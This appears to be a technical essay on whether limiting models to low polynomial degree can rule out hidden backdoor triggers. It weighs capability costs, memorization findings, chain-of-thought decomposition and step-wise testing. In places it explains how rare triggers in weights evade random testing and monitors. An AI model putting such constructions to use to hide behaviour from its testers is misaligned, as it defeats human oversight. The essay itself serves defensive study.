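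Computers usually round numbers to a fixed precision, and rounding is not a polynomial operation. An attacker could therefore choose weights that make a value round to zero except on triggered inputs. Exact whole-number arithmetic avoids this. The numbers roughly double in length with each quadratic layer, which is manageable because a low-degree network has only a few such layers.

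## What would a low-degree limit cost in capability?

A low-degree limit stops a model from doing anything that depends on an exact match of many bits, whether useful or harmful. Such a model can't check a password, compare two long strings or add large numbers without error. Splitting a task into simple steps restores these abilities, but the combined steps can again contain a rare trigger unless someone checks each step separately.

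### Useful rare behavior

Suppose a bank's customer-service model should send one particular customer, identified by a 20-bit account number, to a specialist. The function that recognizes this number has the same form as the spam filter's trigger, and therefore the same degree and probability. A limit of degree 10 rules out both functions. The Fourier expansion depends only on which inputs produce which outputs, so it can't be used to tell a feature from a backdoor.

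Recognizing a long list of accounts still requires a high degree. If the bank has 2²⁰ valid account numbers out of 2⁴⁰ possible ones, a random string is valid with probability 2⁻²⁰, so by the Schwartz lemma a function that recognizes exactly the valid ones has degree at least 20. Recognizing a single 64-bit password requires degree 64.

The same applies to an obscure fact. Suppose only one 40-bit string encodes a certain question. A model that answers it correctly and an otherwise identical model that answers it incorrectly differ on one input in 2⁴⁰, so at least one of them has degree 40 or more.

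The argument assumes that the model's outputs matter on every string, including the nonsense that makes up nearly all random strings. If they don't, a low-degree polynomial can store a great many facts. A degree-2 polynomial on 1,000 bits has 500,501 coefficients, and a developer can usually fit it to almost that many unrelated questions and answers. Its scores on other strings will be meaningless, which is harmless if nobody sends those strings. This method doesn't work for passwords, because people do try wrong ones. It also ruins the sampling test, because the tester no longer has right answers to compare with on random strings.

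### How much do models memorize?

In 2020, Vitaly Feldman argued that losing rare exceptions often reduces accuracy noticeably, because real data has a long tail of cases that are individually rare but common in total. Suppose 100,000 kinds of question each make up one in a million queries. Together they account for 10% of all queries. In a training set of a million examples, about 63% of these kinds appear at least once, and many of them exactly once. A model that memorizes single examples can therefore answer questions of the kinds it has seen, which make up about 6.3% of all queries, instead of guessing.

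Language models memorize on a large scale. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn, and measured how many fewer bits they needed to encode the strings with the model's help. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. On real text, the models memorized until they reached capacity, and only then began to replace memorized details with general patterns.

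The figure depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter with random labels and much smaller models, the smallest of which stored only about 5,000 bits.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models' recall of real facts, such as the founding years of institutions and the work of little-known computer scientists. Among models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, with an estimated gain of 0.13 points a month that was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although other research has found rapid gains per parameter on reasoning tests. Li's explanation is that a model has to store a founding year because it can't be worked out from anything else. The paper is a preprint by a single author at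 a company, and its scores understate the knowledge of models that often refuse to answer. But the results suggest that rare facts take up much of what large models store.

A developer could move the facts out of the model and into a database, where anyone could read the entries, including any planted exception. Li cites earlier findings that looking up unpopular facts works where a model's memory fails. The complete system would still have a high degree because the database software has to match exact strings, but that software is ordinary code that an inspector can read.

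### The degree of common tasks

The table gives the exact degree of some tasks with yes/no outputs.

| Task | Degree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | 1,000 bits: 1,000 |
| Are two m-bit strings equal? | 2m | 32 bits each: 64 |
| Top bit of the sum of two m-bit numbers | 2m | 32 bits each: 64 |
| Is any of n bits True? | n | 1,000 bits: 1,000 |
| Majority of n bits, n odd | n | 999 bits: 999 |
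| Select one of 2ᵐ bits by its number | m + 1 | 1,024 bits: 11 |

In many checksums, each check bit is the parity of some of the message bits, so its degree is the number of bits it covers.

**Equality.** A model must be able to test whether two strings are equal to tell whether the name on a letter matches the name on file. In the ±1 coding, xᵢyᵢ is 1 when two bits agree and −1 when they differ, so two m-bit strings x and y are equal exactly when the product of the m factors (1 + xᵢyᵢ)/2 is 1. Each factor has degree 2, so the product has degree 2m.

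In binary addition, the carry into the next position is the majority of the current bits a and b and the previous carry c. With bits written as ±1, this majority is (a + b + c − abc)/2. The abc term raises the degree of the carry by two at every position. The sum bit is abc, so the top bit of the sum of two 32-bit numbers has degree 64.

Most of the weight is on terms of much lower degree. If E is the average degree of the terms in one carry, weighted by their squared coefficients, the average for the next carry is 1 + E/2. This average starts at 0 and stays below 2. A low-degree formula can therefore add correctly most of the time. For example, a formula that uses only the top ten pairs of bits has degree 20 and gets the top bit wrong in about one random addition in 1,000. A degree limit intended to prevent rare failures would therefore cause some here, when a carry passes through a long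 run of positions, as in 99,999 + 1.

**Counting.** Majority also has most of its weight at low degrees despite its full exact degree. Every yes/no question about how many of n bits are True has a high degree, unless the answer is always the same. Nisan and Szegedy note that the degree is at least n/2, and they cite a proof by von zur Gathen and Roche that it is exactly n when n + 1 is prime. A rule that checks whether at least three of 996 boxes are ticked therefore has degree 996, because 997 is prime. The count itself has degree 1, so a model that outputs the number of ticked boxes and leaves the decision to someone else stays within any limit.

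**Selection.** Choosing an item by its number requires only a low degree. For each possible number, the function multiplies a product that recognizes that number by the corresponding item, then adds up the results. With 1,024 one-bit items, each term uses ten address bits and one item bit, so the degree is 11, although the function depends on 1,034 bits. This is close to the lowest possible degree, because a yes/no function of degree d can depend on at most d · 2^(d−1) inputs, so one that depends on 1,034 bits needs degree at least 9. Finding an item by its content requires a higher degree. To return the bit stored next to a given 40-bit name, the function must compare that name with every name on the list, which takes degree 81.

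### Where language tasks fall

Nobody can compute the degree of a task such as judging a film review, but Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) estimated a related quantity in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*. They estimated how many separate parts of a text could each be changed alone to change the right answer, giving more weight to changes that produce plausible text. They used one language model to suggest replacements and a second model, already accurate at the task, to label the results. They did this for 15 tasks, using at least 150 examples in most of them.

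The film review "A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scored 0.93 on this measure, because the adjectives support one another and replacing one rarely changes the verdict. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scored 1.88, because the model found three separate places where a change could turn the review negative.

Scores for sentiment and other simple text classification were mostly below three. The highest averages came from three tasks that require reasoning: deciding whether one passage implies another, whether two sentences mean the same thing, and which noun a pronoun refers to. In one example of the implication task, changing any of five separate phrases could reverse the answer. As inputs got longer, scores leveled off for text classification but kept rising for the harder tasks.

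A simple model that averages word embeddings did worse on tasks with higher scores. The correlation was −0.71 between a task's score and the share of errors the model removed compared with always giving the most common answer. There was no such relationship for RoBERTa, a large pretrained transformer. To check the labels, Hahn and colleagues asked people to judge the altered texts for two of the tasks, and the resulting scores correlated with the original ones at 0.85 and 0.91.

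A low-degree limit would therefore probably do least harm to sentiment analysis and topic screening, and more to comparing passages or following an argument. But these scores don't give the degree a task needs. For functions of bits, Nisan and Szegedy proved that t separate changes at one input require a degree of at least √(t/2), so five changes imply only that the degree is at least 2. The scores are also averages over ordinary text, so they could miss an unusual passage that needs a far more complex rule.

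### The number of coefficients

A model of limited degree can still be large, because a general polynomial of degree d on n bits has one coefficient for every set of at most d bits.

| Degree | Coefficients for 1,000 bits | Storage at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 2 kilobytes |
| 2 | 500,501 | 1 megabyte |
| 3 | 167 million | 333 megabytes |
| 4 | 41.6 billion | 83 gigabytes |
| 5 | 8.3 trillion | 17 terabytes |
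| 10 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 5 × 10¹¹ terabytes |

A thousand bits is also a very short input, about 59 tokens at 17 bits per token. A 1,000-token message has 17,000 bits, and a general degree-5 polynomial in those bits has about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ coefficients.

Developers can avoid most of these coefficients by restricting the polynomial further. A model that scores each pair of adjacent words the same way wherever it appears needs at most 10 billion weights for a vocabulary of 100,000. If it scored every pair of positions separately, it would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ weights for a 1,000-token message. A polynomial network also computes many high-degree terms from few weights. But each restriction excludes most polynomials of the same degree, so the model loses more capability than it would under the degree limit alone.

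*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) estimates how much training data such functions need. Its bound on a transformer's error grows with the number of Fourier terms in the target function and with the cube of the function's degree. The bound assumes that training finds a solution whose weights are no larger, and whose loss is no sharper, than those of a transformer they construct by hand. For a target made of ten two-bit parities on 20 bits, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 examples if they measure one term of the bound by experiment. The fully proved version needs about 2 billion examples, although there are only about a million 20-bit strings.

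Their construction also allows no more terms than there are input bits. It doesn't cover recognizing a 20-bit account number on ordinary inputs, which takes a million terms even though the rule is only a list of twenty conditions. A model limited to few terms and low degree would need few resources to train, but it would lack this ability too.

### Splitting a task into steps

One could reply that hard tasks consist of easy ones. The parity of eight bits, for example, can be computed by multiplying the bits in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two. Each multiplication has degree 2, and k bits need only log₂ k rounds when k is a power of two.

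*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that training on intermediate steps can make an infeasible task feasible. The task was to learn the parity of a hidden half of the input bits, which earlier work had shown that gradient-based methods can't do efficiently from the final answers alone. A simple recurrent network can learn it in a number of updates that grows polynomially with the input length if the training data include the result of every intermediate step. The same holds for every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, provided that the data include enough intermediate results. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions can't be learned efficiently by any method without those results.

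Wies and colleagues cite an experiment that found a similar effect in addition. A language model added eight-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy when it wrote out intermediate calculations, compared with about 35% when it didn't.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extended the parity result to a one-layer transformer that repeatedly reads its own output. At each step, attention averages two earlier values, each 1 or −1. A fixed function then turns an average of 0, which means the values differ, into −1, and an average of 1 or −1, which means they agree, into 1. The result is the product of the two values. When the correct intermediate results are supplied during training, one large weight update is enough to learn which pairs to multiply.

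They then trained transformers on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with 32 hidden bits in the parity. Without intermediate labels, the model learned nothing. With intermediate labels alone, errors in early steps caused errors in later ones, and the final answer was still no better than chance. The model succeeded when training supplied the correct earlier results or delayed later steps until the earlier ones gave useful outputs.

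Later work has relaxed the need for written steps:

- *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a model in phases, one more bit at a time, and lets it pass on its intermediate result as a list of numbers instead of a word. It learned parities of hidden subsets much better than a model that had only the same sequence of training data.
- Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove that a transformer with log₂ k layers can absorb the steps for a k-bit parity into its hidden layers, in log₂ k stages of training. It then answers directly, and a tester has no written steps to read.

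Reasoning steps help much more with calculation than with recall. Li compared 30 models with and without a reasoning mode. Reasoning before answering raised scores by an average of 2.3 points but did not help with the most obscure facts.

### What happens to the guarantee

If each step computes a polynomial of degree at most d in earlier results, the degree can grow by a factor of d per step, reaching dᵀ after T steps. Successive layers of multiplication in a polynomial network have the same effect.

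How fast the degree grows depends on how the steps connect. The degree of a running parity that takes in one new bit at a time rises by only one per step. But some functions reach the limit exactly. Nisan and Szegedy start with the function that is True when exactly one or two of three bits are True, which has degree 2, and repeatedly replace each input with a new copy of that function. After k levels, the result reads 3ᵏ bits and has degree 2ᵏ.

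The 32-bit trigger built from five layers of pairwise multiplication works the same way. An error in any of its two-bit ANDs would affect at least a quarter of that AND's possible inputs, but the complete trigger fires on one in 4.3 billion random inputs.

Lowering the limit on each step doesn't give an intermediate level of safety. A yes/no step of exact degree 1 can only copy or negate a single bit, or ignore its input, so a chain of such steps can do no more than one step. Degree 2 allows NAND, and enough NAND steps can compute anything a digital circuit can. If the steps are thresholded, degree 1 is enough. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) cites a proof by Malach that a series of linear predictors, each reading the earlier outputs, can learn any efficiently computable function from suitable step-by-step examples.

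Average accuracy holds up much better under composition. Wies and colleagues show that the final answer's error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, where each step's rate is measured with correct earlier results. With 31 steps that each fail on one input in a million, the final answer is wrong on at most 31 inputs in a million. But like other limits on average error, this bound doesn't exclude rare triggers.

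A tester can still get a strong guarantee by testing the steps instead of the final answer. Suppose a program has 31 steps of degree at most 2, and the tester knows what each should compute. If a step is wrong on any input, it is wrong on at least a quarter of all inputs. With 28 random tests per step, or 868 in total, the tester can be 99% confident that every step, and therefore the whole program, is correct on every input. Testing only the final answer would take about 20 billion inputs.

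To compare each step with its correct function, a person must be able to set the step's inputs directly, and the list of steps must be fixed in advance. A language model that reasons in text meets neither condition. One network produces all the steps, each step can depend on everything written so far, and the model itself determines which step comes next, so there is no list of correct functions to compare with.

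### Low-degree models for narrow jobs

The limit is more practical for a model with one simple job, especially if the developer can choose the steps. But suppose the benefits office wants a person to review every application with at least one of 30 warning signs, and each sign appears independently in 1% of applications. About 26% of applications have at least one. A decision tree of depth 10 can check at most ten signs per application. Without false alarms, it therefore flags at most 9.6% of all applications and misses nearly two-thirds of those that need review.

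Three such trees, each covering ten signs, would find them all. An application then goes to review if any of the three trees flags it. The combined rule has degree 30, and testing it would take about 5 billion random applications. Testing each tree separately takes about 5,800, or 17,500 in total. The office keeps both the full rule and the guarantee, as long as it can query each tree and confirm its depth.

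The evidence on how accurately low-degree models would monitor text is indirect. Hahn and colleagues cite good results from fairly simple networks on film reviews, customer reviews, opinion polarity and whether a sentence is subjective. But they report that simple word-based models perform essentially at chance on many tasks in GLUE, a set of harder language tests. A low-degree monitor might therefore be good at detecting a hostile tone but probably not a contradiction between two paragraphs.

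Those simple networks aren't exactly low-degree. Averaging the word representations has degree 1 if each word counts as one input, but the later layers are not polynomials. The networks' accuracy shows that a task doesn't require much sensitivity to individual words, but testing a polynomial of fixed degree would give stronger evidence. A degree-1 model also can't give "not bad" a score that differs from the sum of the scores for "not" and "bad". Scoring adjacent pairs fixes this at degree 2, but a negation three words away from the word it modifies needs more terms.

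The most accurate option is to put a simple classifier on top of a large pretrained model. Hahn and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps so much because the large model handles the sensitive part of the computation, so a low-sensitivity classifier can get the answer from its features. But restricting only the classifier doesn't protect against triggers in the pretrained model, which can change the features the classifier receives even if it has degree 1 and weights that anyone can read.
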